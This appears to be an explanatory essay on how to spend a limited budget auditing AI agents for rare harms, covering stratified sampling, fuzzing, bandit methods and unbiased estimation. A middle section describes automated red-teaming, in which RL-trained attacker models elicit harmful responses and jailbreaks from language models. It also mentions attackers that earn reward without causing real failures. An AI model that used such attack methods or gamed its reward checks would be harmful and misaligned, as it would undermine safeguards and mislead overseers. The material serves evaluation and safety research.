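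An extreme case shows where the factor of k comes from. Suppose the agent handles ten types of task, and nearly all the tasks belong to one type. For each type, there is a 1% chance that the agent always fails and a 99% chance that it never does. Ten random readings will probably all come from the most common type, so they have about a 1% chance of finding a failure, the same as a single reading. Taking one reading from each type gives a 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% chance, almost ten times as high.

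Repeated readings from one stratum are less useful when its tasks tend to succeed or fail together, so it helps to spread readings across strata. The A/B example shows a milder version of this effect. An auditor who thinks either stratum is equally likely to be the riskier one has a 65% chance of finding a failure with an even split. With uniform sampling, the chance is 25% or 84%, depending on which stratum is riskier, for an average of 55%. The two failure rates in this example aren't independent, but Gutjahr also found partition testing consistently better in a related model with dependent rates.

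This advantage is in finding faults, but the faults found may not be the ones that do the most harm. In the ten-type case, nine of the types make up almost none of the agent's work, so even if the agent always fails on one of those nine, the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks end in harm could still be true.

### How much more a better test can cost

All these comparisons give both methods the same number of tests, but targeted tests often cost more. Someone has to sort the tasks into strata, and risky tasks may have longer transcripts. Frankl and colleagues derive a simple rule for a program with a single rare fault. Targeted testing is better if

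d × T_D > q × T_R

where d is the chance that one targeted test finds the fault, q is the chance that one random test finds it, and T_D and T_R are the numbers of each that the budget can buy.

The same reasoning applies to the A/B example. If the ranking is right, a reading from A is 2 / 0.29 = 6.9 times as likely to find a harmful task as a random reading. If each reading from A uses seven times as much of the budget, the budget covers only 14 of them. The chance of finding a failure then falls from 87% to 24.6%, just below the 25.2% from uniform sampling.

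*A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) found a limit that applies even to an ideal method. In its model, a program's inputs are divided into groups, and either every input in a group fails or none does. The ideal method never tests the same group twice, but each of its tests takes c times as long as a random one. Progress is the share of inputs that belong to groups tested at least once. The ideal method progresses steadily, while random testing starts fast and slows down as more of its tests fall in groups it has already tested.

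With 100 equal groups and c = 2, random testing has covered 55% of the inputs by the time the ideal method has covered 40%. They draw level at 80%, after 160 random tests or 80 ideal ones, and the ideal method is ahead from then on. For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul show that the ideal method can reach a coverage level x sooner on average only if c is below approximately

1 / (ex − ex²)

where e ≈ 2.718 and x is at least about 63%. For 90% coverage the limit is 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, an ideal test that takes more than 41 is too slow. This is a ceiling, and in their experiments the ideal method had to be considerably faster than that to win. With equal groups, for instance, the limit at 90% coverage is only about 2.6.

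Böhme and Paul therefore propose starting with random tests and switching to the systematic method once it is expected to discover more new groups per unit of time. In their simulations, this hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better. An auditor could likewise spend the first few hours on random transcripts and build detailed strata only if the audit will be long enough to justify the effort. But real strata are much less uniform than the groups in this model, so finding no problems in one transcript doesn't show that the rest of the stratum has none.

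### Reading more cases or checking each one more thoroughly

The auditor also has to decide how thoroughly to check each case. In *DEPTHBENCHCAD*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with five AI systems that write computer-aided design (CAD) programs. Such a program might produce a correct part at first, then break when an engineer changes the diameter of a hole. The researchers prepared 16 edits for each design task and checked every program after every edit, which gave 28,800 results for the main set of tasks. They used these results to simulate audits with smaller budgets.

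They wanted to estimate how often a system fails on a random edit to a random program for a random task. If an audit covers q tasks, g programs per task and k edits per program, the variance of its estimate is

σ_T²/q + σ_G²/(qg) + (1/k − 1/16) × σ_E²/(qg)

Here σ_T² measures how much failure rates differ between tasks, σ_G² how much they differ between programs written for the same task, and σ_E² how much results differ between edits to the same program. Checking more edits per program shrinks only the last term. With a fixed budget, it also leaves less for tasks and programs, which makes the other terms larger.

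For the system whose programs took the least budget to generate, checking all 16 edits per program instead of 4 raised the squared error of the estimate by 69%. The auditor knew each program's failure rate exactly, but the budget covered only 48 programs instead of 184. For another system, the same change cut the error by 58%. Generating one of its programs used as much of the budget as checking 16 edits, so the extra checks added relatively little to the total for each program, and the number of tasks fell only from 46 to 30.

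Yang and colleagues tested whether variance and cost measurements from a separate set of tasks could predict when deeper checking would help. The predictions were right in nine of ten comparisons, and in all ten on a second set of tasks after they took new measurements there. The measurements were less useful for choosing an exact allocation. In the main set, no optimised allocation did better on average than always checking all 16 edits. Full calibration also cost two to nearly six times as much as the audit it was meant to improve, so it makes sense only for an auditor who can reuse the results many times.

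Experts reading transcripts face a similar choice. Suppose a careful reading takes an hour and catches every harm, while a quick one takes 15 minutes and catches half. With 100 hours and a failure rate of 0.29%, careful reading has a 25% chance of finding a harmful task, and quick reading has a 44% chance because it covers 400 tasks. But if quick readers always miss a certain kind of harm, such as a refund that looks normal until someone checks the customer's account, reading more tasks quickly won't find it.

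### Finding failures and making the system more reliable

Frankl and colleagues warned that finding the most failures may not produce the most reliable program. They judge testing methods by *delivered reliability*, meaning how rarely the program fails in normal use after engineers fix what the tests found. They use *failure regions* instead of counting "faults", because two programmers can fix the same failure in different ways. A failure region is the set of failing inputs that one fix removes.

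Suppose a failure region causes failures at rate q in normal use, and each test has a chance d of hitting it. After T tests, the region remains with probability (1 − d)^T, so it contributes q(1 − d)^T to the expected remaining failure rate. Operational testing copies normal use, so d equals q, while in debug testing d depends on where the testers look.

Suppose the agent has two faults. It misreads the refund policy, which harms 25 tasks in 10,000, and mishandles an unusual date format, which harms 1 in 10,000. The debug testers are good at finding date problems.

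| | 100 debug tests | 100 operational tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per test of hitting the policy fault | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| Chance per test of hitting the date fault | 5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of finding at least one failure | 99.5% | 23% |
| Expected harmful tasks per 10,000 after fixes | 22.6 | 20.5 |

On average, operational testing leaves the agent slightly more reliable than debug testing does, even though it usually finds nothing. Debug testing almost always finds a fault, but it is usually the date fault, and fixing that barely improves reliability. The comparison assumes that testers notice every failure and that each fix removes its whole failure region without creating new failures.

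In a 1994 analysis that Chen and colleagues summarise, Li and Malaiya recommend concentrating a small budget on the most frequently used parts of a program, and spreading tests more evenly when the goal is very high reliability and testing will be extensive. Frankl and colleagues add that once the remaining failures are extremely rare in normal use, operational testing has almost no chance of finding them. Only a deliberate search for failures could then improve the program further, though it can't prove that the program has reached that level of reliability.

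Fixes also make old quotas outdated. Hamlet and Taylor point out that once programmers correct the faults a group of tests was designed to expose, passing those tests again means little. Suppose engineers fix every failure in stratum A, but the auditor still gives A half of the 100 readings. The chance of finding a remaining failure in B is then 5%, compared with 9% under uniform sampling.

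## Choosing the next test from the results so far

Unlike an auditor with fixed quotas, an adaptive auditor can act on what the experts find. The adaptive auditor states a property that should always hold, chooses a case that might violate it, checks that case, and uses the result to choose the next one. Software engineers automated parts of this loop long before anyone applied it to AI agents.

### Properties and the inputs that break them

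An ordinary software test checks one example, such as whether sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. In *property-based testing*, an engineer writes a rule that should hold for every input, such as "sorting never changes the length of a list", and a tool generates many inputs to find one that breaks the rule. For the refund agent, the rule could be that no refund exceeds what the customer paid. The tool would generate orders with discounts, partial returns and foreign currencies until a refund was too large. The tool would then simplify that order step by step, keeping only the details that cause the failure.

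The hardest part is thinking of good properties. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave this job to an AI agent. The agent read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, proposed properties, wrote and ran the tests, and examined the failures. It produced 984 bug reports for about $5.56 each. In one, a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative random numbers when it should return only non-negative ones, and the maintainers accepted a fix.

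A property derived from the code can't expose a rule that the code applies consistently but wrongly. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested 25 applications that AI agents had built from written requirements. One testing agent derived properties from the requirements before looking at the code, and another worked from the code alone. The first found 126 candidate bugs and the second found 113, but only 70 of the 169 distinct bugs appeared in both sets. Of the bugs found only from the requirements, 61% were broken workflows or wrong calculations, while about half of those found only from the code were badly handled inputs. On a benchmark with planted bugs, where both agents worked from the same technical documentation, they mostly found the same bugs (288 of 342).

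An auditor should take the properties to test from the company's refund policy as well as from the agent's instructions. If the instructions misstate the policy, an agent that follows them perfectly will pass every test based on them.

### Steering inputs toward a suspect part

Property-based testing often generates each input without regard to earlier results, whereas *fuzzing* tools build new inputs from old ones. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) describes the basic loop. The tool picks an input from its collection, changes it at random, runs the program on the result, and saves any input that causes a crash so that a person can inspect it. Most tools also keep inputs that reach new parts of the program, so that later changes can start from them.

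*Directed fuzzing* aims this loop at a chosen part of the program, such as recently changed code. The tool measures how close each input came to the target and makes more variants of the closest ones, as *The Progress, Challenges, and Perspectives of Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2020) explains. AFLGo, the tool that introduced the approach, first explores as many paths through the program as it can and only then concentrates on inputs near the target, according to *Directed Greybox Fuzzing via Large Language Model* (2025).

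Favoring the tests that come closest to the target can miss the failure. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing with Stepwise Constraint Focusing* (2023) gives the example of a program that uses memory after releasing it. The step that releases the memory usually isn't on the shortest path to the target, so the inputs that score best may skip the step that causes the bug. Similarly, if harm happens only when a customer changes an address halfway through a conversation, an auditor who chooses conversations that go straight to a refund could miss it.

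### A search that can end in a proof

Fuzzing ends when it finds a bug or runs out of time. *Property-directed reachability*, also known as IC3, can prove that a particular bug is impossible, but it needs a precise model of the system that covers every possible state and every step between states.

Suppose a company's payment software handles refunds in a fixed order. An employee approves a refund, the software adds it to a queue, and the software then pays it. Only approved refunds can enter the queue, and nobody can withdraw an approval. The property is that the software never pays an unapproved refund. The search works backwards:

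1. Start with the bad state, in which the software has paid an unapproved refund.
2. Find the states that could lead there in one step. The only one is an unapproved refund waiting in the queue.
3. Check whether the software can reach that state. It can't, so record a new rule: every refund in the queue has approval.
4. Check whether any step can break the new rule or the original property while both hold. None can, so the property always holds.

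Now suppose employees can withdraw an approval while a refund is in the queue. In step 3, the search finds a sequence that leads to the bad state: approve, queue, withdraw, pay. This counterexample is real, so the company has a bug to fix.

For larger systems, the algorithm keeps a separate set of possible states for each number of steps from the start. It stops with a proof when two consecutive sets become identical, as *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *CIll* (2026) describes how the algorithm also makes each new rule as general as it can by dropping details that don't matter, so that one rule excludes many similar states. *Property Directed Reachability for Generalized Petri Nets* (2022) notes that some other methods are good at finding counterexamples but may perform poorly at proving that none exist.

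The proof is only as reliable as the model of the system, and nobody has a complete list of states and steps for an agent built on a language model. An auditor can use this method on the approval software around the agent, but still has to sample the agent's own decisions.

### Choosing a group by its results

Deciding which group of tasks to sample next is an example of the *multi-armed bandit problem*. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler facing a slot machine with several levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. The gambler can learn the rates only by playing, and each play on a poor lever uses up a chance to play a better one. For the auditor, each group of tasks is a lever and each harmful task found is a payout.

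Always choosing the option with the best record can miss a better one. Suppose the gambler has tried two levers 1,000 times each, winning 600 times on the first and 400 on the second, and has tried a third only five times, winning twice. A gambler who always chose the lever with the best record would almost certainly never try the third again, although five tries are too few to rule out that it is the best. *Thompson sampling*, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, instead chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Russo and colleagues calculate those probabilities as about 82% for the first lever, 0% for the second and 18% for the third.

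To apply this, the auditor represents uncertainty about each group's failure rate with a *Beta distribution*, written Beta(α, β), which has an average of α / (α + β). Beta(1, 1) treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The procedure is:

1. Draw a random failure rate from each group's distribution.
2. Read a task from the group with the highest draw.
3. Add 1 to that group's α if the task was harmful, or 1 to its β if it was harmless, and start again.

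The table follows three updates, starting from Beta(1, 1) for every group.

| Latest result | Refunds | Edits | Answers | Chance that the next reading is a refund / edit / answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| Harmful refund | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 50% / 25% / 25% |
| Harmless edit | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(1, 1) | 60% / 10% / 30% |
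| Harmless refund | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(1, 1) | 40% / 17% / 43% |

In the last row, refunds and answers both average one half. Answers are still slightly more likely to come next, because nobody has read one yet, so their draws vary more.

Beta(1, 1) is a strange starting point for a rare harm because it puts the expected share of harmful tasks at 50%. Beta(1, 99), with an average of 1%, is more realistic. Finding one harmful task then raises the group's average to about 2%, while finding one harmless task lowers it only to 0.99%. If all 100 readings find no harm, the auditor never has a reason to favour any group, and Thompson sampling divides the readings about evenly.

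The *upper-confidence-bound rule* uses no random draws. The auditor adds a bonus for uncertainty to each group's observed failure rate and reads from the group with the highest total. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives the most common version, from 2002 work by Auer and colleagues:

observed failure rate + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of readings so far and n is the number in that group. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that a group can have a high total because it fails often, because few people have looked at it, or both. After 30 readings, the totals might be:

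| Group | Readings | Harmful | Observed rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 15 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Edits | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Answers | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

The rule selects an answer to read next, even though only refunds have caused harm. Its bonuses are so much larger than the failure rates that it mostly evens out the number of readings of each kind.

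This rule's mathematical guarantee is useless for an audit this small. The guarantee limits how many fewer failures the auditor finds than someone who always reads from the worst group. With two groups, the limit is, apart from a constant, ln(T) divided by the gap between their failure rates. T is the total number of readings. For 100 readings and a gap of one percentage point, the limit is about 460 failures, but the auditor could find at most 100. Such guarantees are more useful to websites that choose between advertisements, because they can run millions of trials.

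### What adaptive choice gained in the airline study

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used a form of Thompson sampling in their September 2026 study of 824 recorded airline trials. Their rule draws a failure rate for each scenario and multiplies it by the scenario's impact weight. It also uses 17 features, such as whether the task involves a payment, to predict failure rates for untested scenarios. Each prediction counts as much as two observed trials.

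The researchers tested each rule on recorded trials instead of running the agent again. Each time a rule chose a scenario, they revealed one of that scenario's trials. They repeated the whole replay 30 times with the trials in different orders. The table shows how much of the impact-weighted total each rule found, compared with perfect foresight.

| Rule | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
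| Uniform | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling × impact, no features | 81.8% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling × impact, with features | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

The second and third rules also picked a scenario at random 10% of the time. At 50 trials, choosing scenarios by observed failure rate times impact achieves most of the gain over uniform allocation, without Thompson sampling. The features add about four percentage points at 50 trials and nothing at 300, where Thompson sampling's exploration adds about eight. By 700 trials, the adaptive rules have found almost all the recorded failures.

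The study can't show that the adaptive rule is as good at finding different problems as the 86% figure suggests. The paper's cost figures imply that the adaptive rule's 50 trials included about 44 failures, compared with about 22 for uniform allocation. So the adaptive rule found about twice as many failures, and the rest of its 3.5-fold lead came from choosing scenarios with higher impact weights. The researchers chose those weights, and different weights would have changed the lead.

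The metric also counts every failure on the same scenario equally, although the tenth is much less useful than the first to engineers looking for things to fix. With 50 trials, uniform allocation runs 50 different scenarios once each, so its 22 failures come from 22 different scenarios. The adaptive rule can run one scenario up to 17 times. The paper doesn't report how many scenarios the adaptive rule's 44 failures came from, and it could be fewer than 22.

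Replay was a sensible, low-effort way to compare rules, but all the data came from GPT-4o, a model first released in 2024, on one airline benchmark. The results are good evidence that adaptive allocation helps when failures are common, as they were here, and concentrated in certain scenarios, but weak evidence about an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks.

### Counting different failures

Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, did count how many different tasks an agent failed, using the same family of benchmarks with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Their method saves the state of a conversation before each customer message. An AI model picks the message where a change would affect the agent most and writes three alternatives. The software then resumes the conversation with the alternative least like the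 original.

Each version of the test ran 12 conversations per task. The baseline ran all 12 from the beginning, while the others ran eight from the beginning and resumed four from a saved point.

| Version | Failed conversations per 100,000 tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
| Resume from a chosen point | 15.1 | 75 |
| Also write a new customer message | 15.8 | 80 |
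| Also pick the least similar message | 16.2 | 81 |

Resuming conversations without changing the customer's message found more failures for the money but exposed fewer failing tasks than the baseline. An auditor who looked only at failures for the money would have called that an improvement. Resuming with new messages exposed more failing tasks than the baseline, but only three more.

A model trained on earlier results can also predict which untested cases will fail, so that the auditor checks only those most likely to. Researchers call this *active learning* when the model keeps learning from the cases it selects. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model only once, on the training records of agents that park a car, drive one, or keep a humanoid robot upright in simulation. The model predicts, step by step, how a proposed test would unfold and scores the agent's chance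 of failure. With the same number of real simulator runs, the best version found 22% to 79% more new failures than the best earlier method, depending on the task. The study left out replays of known failures and grouped the rest by behaviour, so its results are better evidence of different failures than the airline total.

### Searching for harmful behaviour in language models

*Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for harmful behaviour. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another, rewarding the attacker when a classifier rated the other model's reply as toxic. Bayesian optimisation, a long-established approach, fits a statistical model to the results so far and tests next where that model predicts failure or is very uncertain. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) uses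 Bayesian optimisation to choose tests for decision-making agents and updates the statistical model's predictions as results arrive.

*Red-Bandit* (2025) treats attack styles as slot machine levers and learns which style works best against each model. It outperformed an earlier method once it had enough queries to try the styles properly. The styles it settles on also give developers a rough profile of a model's weaknesses.

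In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that got harmful responses from GPT-4.1 on about 90% of test requests, but they found that it came to rely on a narrow set of approaches.

### Settling on one kind of failure

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three training runs that rewarded the attacker only for success. The attacker's first attempt worked on at most 4% of the test requests at the start and on 58% to 85% after 12 rounds. The variety among its attacks on a given request fell by 37% to 39%. One family of attacks grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% near the end, though the final share ranged from 32% to 79% between runs.

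An early check could have missed the drop in variety. In two of the three runs variety rose at first, and after eight rounds no run had met Tava's test for a clear loss of a quarter. The measure depends partly on attack length, and comparing attacks of similar length reduces the final loss to about 30%. Tava decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, so the stated uncertainty is probably too small, but the drop appeared in all three runs.

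A reward based only on success doesn't favour new kinds of attack over familiar ones, so the search can narrow to repeats of attacks that already work. Scoring attacks one at a time doesn't reveal this narrowing, because each repeat still scores well. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the narrowing shows up only in measures of the whole set of attacks, such as its diversity or how many tasks it covers.

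This matters if developers use the attacks to make a model safer. After Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a model to resist their attacker, the model gave harmful responses to 4.7% of requests on one standard benchmark, but to 24% on a collection of jailbreaks in a different style. They suggest that the attacker's narrow range of attacks may partly explain the difference.

They also tried two remedies that work on the attacker's choice of individual words. One improved variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. Rewarding variety in strategy works better, and *CoFiBreak* (2026), which does this, found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest competing method. But it recognises only strategies on a fixed list, so it can't reward a new kind of attack. *CoFiBreak* also shows that a common measure of variety, the distance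 between numerical representations of two texts, can be misleading, since attacks may look different only because they ask for different things.

Rewards for variety have drawbacks too. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding one slightly reduced success on the kinds of request used in training, but increased success on other kinds and made the attacks more varied. It also made training collapse when used with the settings that had worked best without it.

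A simpler remedy for an auditor reading transcripts is to count only new kinds of failure. Suppose three of six refunds are harmful, all because the agent misread the same policy. Starting from Beta(1, 1), ordinary counting gives Beta(4, 4), with a mean of 50%. Counting the two repeats as harmless gives Beta(2, 6), with a mean of 25%, so Thompson sampling shifts toward other groups. The 25% roughly estimates the chance that another refund will reveal a new kind of failure, so the auditor should also keep the ordinary counts to estimate the failure rate.

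### Following the judge's mistakes

Many adaptive searches use an AI judge to decide whether a case failed, because experts are too slow. The search then seeks out whatever the judge flags, including harmless cases that the judge gets wrong. If p is the true failure rate in a group, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake, the share of cases flagged is

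p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures everywhere. It rarely flags harmless database edits, but it often misunderstands refund conversations in Portuguese.

| Group | Truly harmful | False alarms | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database edits | 2% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Refunds in Portuguese | 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% |

An adaptive rule would concentrate on the Portuguese refunds, even though the edits are 20 times as likely to be harmful. Only about one in 63 flags on those refunds would be real. If the judge instead missed a common harm in a group, that group would look safe and the rule would test it less.

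The Python bug hunt shows how large this problem can be. The AI agent reported a bug only after examining the failure and deciding that it was real. Yet when two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 reports, after excluding the lowest-scoring fifth, they judged only 56% to be valid. The agent once reported a function for calculating Easter because it returned dates that weren't Sundays. The maintainers explained that this was intended, because of differences between calendars, so the tested property was wrong.

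Ranking the reports helped. An AI model using an improved scoring guide gave 21 reports the top score, and the researchers found 18 of them valid. But this was a small set, and the result doesn't show how many real bugs had lower scores. The expert judgments weren't perfectly reliable either, since the two reviewers often disagreed before discussing their answers.

Attackers trained with reinforcement learning can also find ways to score well without causing a real failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues added fixed checks that cancel the reward in known cases, such as when the attacking model answers the harmful request itself instead of getting the target to do so. *Red-Bandit* trained its attacker with one judge and measured success with others, and the attacks still did well. A second judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first, so an auditor with some expert time should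 have an expert confirm each flag before it influences the next choice. The expert also needs to read some unflagged cases to find failures the judge missed.

### Never going back to a group that looked safe

Suppose 5% of database edits are harmful. An auditor who reads ten of them has a 60% chance of finding no harmful ones. Suppose that happens, and two of the 20 refund tasks read so far were harmful. If the auditor always picks the next task from the category with the highest observed rate of harm, they will never read another edit, because the observed rate for refunds can fall but can't reach zero.

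Thompson sampling with Beta(1, 1) priors would still have a 27% chance of picking an edit to read next when choosing between these two groups. After 50 harmless edits, with the refund record unchanged, the chance would be 2%. The lower chance is reasonable if the agent stays the same, but a model update can make the old readings misleading, and the auditor can then give them less weight. Counting the 50 harmless edits as ten would raise the chance back to 27%.

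Xu and colleagues took 4,547 parking tests recorded during an agent's training and reran them with the finished agent. Some of the recorded results were outdated, as 71 failures became passes and 20 passes became failures. Those 20 made up roughly 30% of all the failures in the new runs, and a search that relied on the old passes would have avoided all 20 of those tests.

The simplest protection is a *random share*, a part of the budget reserved for cases drawn at random, whatever their risk score or group record. It works well for frequent failures. If the agent has started to fail on every task of a type that makes up 10% of its work, 20 random readings have an 88% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails on only one in ten of those tasks, the chance falls to 18%. A small random share can correct a badly mistaken ranking, but it can't show that the neglected groups are safe.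 Maji and Ghose Chowdhury similarly warn that scenarios with few trials are unexamined rather than verified as safe.

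## Estimating the overall failure rate from a targeted sample

Suppose the auditor has read 100 tasks, and the company wants to know what share of all 10,000 tasks ended in harm. Stratum A again holds the 10% of tasks that look risky, and stratum B holds the other 90%. The auditor read 80 tasks in A and found two harmful ones, then read 20 in B and found none. Two of the 100 tasks read were harmful, but this 2% isn't the agent's overall failure rate, because 80% of the readings came from A, which holds only 10% of the tasks.

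### Weighting each result by its chance of selection

To correct this, the auditor weights each reading by the number of tasks it represents. The auditor read 80 of A's 1,000 tasks, so each task there had an 8% chance of selection, and each reading represents 1 / 0.08 = 12.5 tasks. The auditor read 20 of B's 9,000 tasks, so each reading there represents 450 tasks. The two harmful tasks found in A represent 25 harmful tasks in the month, and the readings in B add none because they were all clean. The estimated failure rate is 25 / 10,000 = 0.25%, an eighth of the raw figure.

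This method is the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. For N cases, it is

(1/N) × the sum of yᵢ / πᵢ over all checked cases

where yᵢ is 1 if case i is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and πᵢ is its inclusion probability. Case i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and adds yᵢ / πᵢ when it does, so on average it adds exactly yᵢ. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated audits equals the true rate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove this for random samples within strata. Their proof works for any way of forming the strata and any fixed division of the readings, as long as every stratum gets at least one. A bad risk score can't bias the estimate, though it can make it much less precise.

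The auditor must know the inclusion probability of every checked case, and every case in the population must have a nonzero probability. An expert who picks 80 transcripts because they look suspicious can't calculate the weights. An auditor who puts all 100 readings in A has no data on B. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what the results alone establish without random selection. In this example, the readings show that two tasks were harmful and 98 weren't, so the month's total of harmful tasks could be anything from 2 to 9,902.

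### What 20 clean readings leave open

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. If one of the 20 tasks in B had been harmful, it would have counted as 450 harmful tasks, and the estimate would have risen from 0.25% to 4.75%.

With no failures in 20 readings, the 95% upper bound on B's failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 14%. Since B is 90% of the work, it could add up to 12.5 percentage points to the overall rate. With two failures in 80 readings, A's upper bound is 7.7%, but that would add only 0.8 points, so almost all the uncertainty in the overall rate comes from B.

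If 90 of the readings had gone to B and all had been clean, B could add only about 3 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A would have had the other ten readings, and even if those were also clean, it could add up to 2.6 points.

The usual margin of error hides this problem. The standard formula estimates the uncertainty in each stratum from how much its results vary. Because B's 20 results are all the same, the formula treats B's failure rate as known to be zero and gives a 95% interval that reaches only about 0.6%. When a stratum's sample contains no failures, the auditor should calculate that stratum's upper bound separately.

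The estimate doesn't refute the company's claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 either. Two failures in 80 readings are compatible with a failure rate in A as low as 0.45%, which would mean about five harmful tasks in the month.

### Neyman allocation

An auditor who cares most about the overall rate can choose the division of readings that makes the estimate most precise. Suppose stratum h holds a share Wₕ of the tasks and gets nₕ readings, and its results have standard deviation σₕ. Ignoring a small correction for never reading the same task twice, the variance of the estimate is the sum over all strata of

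Wₕ² × σₕ² / nₕ

One more reading in stratum h lowers the variance by about Wₕ²σₕ² / nₕ². If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a reading from the stratum with the smaller reduction to the one with the larger improves the estimate. The best division therefore makes the reduction equal in every stratum, which requires nₕ to be proportional to Wₕ × σₕ. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*.

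For a yes-or-no result with failure rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is close to √p when failures are rare. A stratum with 100 times the failure rate should therefore get only about ten times as many readings per task.

In the earlier detection example, 2% of A's tasks and 0.1% of B's ended in harm. The standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.032, so Wₕσₕ is 0.014 for A and 0.028 for B. Neyman allocation therefore assigns 33 of the 100 readings to A and 67 to B. An auditor who only wanted to find a failure would use all 100 on A. The table gives the estimate's standard error (the typical size of its error) in percentage points.

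| Division of the 100 readings | Ranking right (true rate 0.29%) | Ranking wrong (true rate 1.81%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.54 | 1.33 |
| 33 from A, 67 from B | 0.42 | 1.54 |
| 80 from A, 20 from B | 0.66 | 2.82 |

If the ranking is right, uniform sampling would need about 160 readings to match Neyman allocation with 100. If the ranking is wrong, Neyman allocation does worse than uniform sampling, because it moves readings away from the stratum where the results vary most. The 80/20 split does worse than uniform sampling either way.

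A poor risk score does the most damage when it predicts a failure rate close to zero for a stratum. The formula then gives that stratum almost no readings, so a single unexpected failure there gets a very large weight. Liu and colleagues guard against this by adding 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation. Since the standard deviation of a yes-or-no result is at most 0.5, no stratum can get more than 1.67 times as many readings per task as another, apart from rounding. Choi and colleagues point out, however, that proportional quotas give the tightest bound on the chance of a large error when the auditor assumes nothing about the failure rates.

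### Using early results without biasing the estimate

Neyman allocation depends on failure rates that the auditor doesn't know yet. The auditor can read a few tasks from each stratum first and use the results to divide the rest of the budget. But then a simple average of each stratum's results is biased, even if the auditor picked every task at random from that stratum.

Suppose 5% of database edits are harmful. The auditor reads ten, then reads 40 more only if at least one of the ten was harmful. All ten are clean 60% of the time, and the auditor then stops and records a rate of zero. Otherwise the auditor reads all 50, and the recorded rate averages 6.5%. Over many audits the average is 0.4 × 6.5% = 2.6%, about half the true rate. The average is too low because extra readings pull high early results back toward the true rate, but the auditor never reads more after a result of zero.

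Choi and colleagues avoid this bias by keeping the two stages separate. If a stratum has N tasks and the auditor reads m of them in the first stage, the estimated number of harmful tasks is

harmful tasks found in the first stage + (N − m) × failure rate in the second stage

The second stage is a random sample of the tasks that the first stage left unread, so the estimate is unbiased however the auditor chose the second-stage quotas, as long as every stratum with unread tasks gets some second-stage readings. The first stage helps little beyond improving those quotas. If the auditor first reads ten of 3,000 edits, those results count for only ten edits, and the second stage has to represent the other 2,990.

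Neyman allocation can be only slightly more accurate than proportional quotas. In their October 2026 study, Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark, using the model's stated confidence to form strata. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. With 200 human labels, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when each stratum got an equal number of labels, and 2.46 points with proportional quotas. Neyman allocation using the true variances, which no real auditor would know, reduced the error only to 2.41 points. Equal quotas did badly because most answers fell into one or two confidence bands, so many of the labels went to bands that had little effect on the overall rate.

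The standard formula gives an error of about 2.8 points for simple random sampling, so proportional quotas achieved most of the available gain. They did so even though the models' stated confidence was often badly wrong. On a second benchmark, with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, one by nearly 60 points. Inaccurate confidence can still be useful because the strata only have to separate answers with different error rates, and the human labels then measure those rates.

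### Tax audits that find money and measure the gap

According to GAO, the IRS audits some returns at random to estimate how much tax goes unpaid (the *tax gap*) and others because they seem likely to need a large correction. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. At the time, the random sample covered about 15,000 returns a year, and the IRS didn't use the risk-selected audits in the part of its tax gap estimate that covers misreported individual income.

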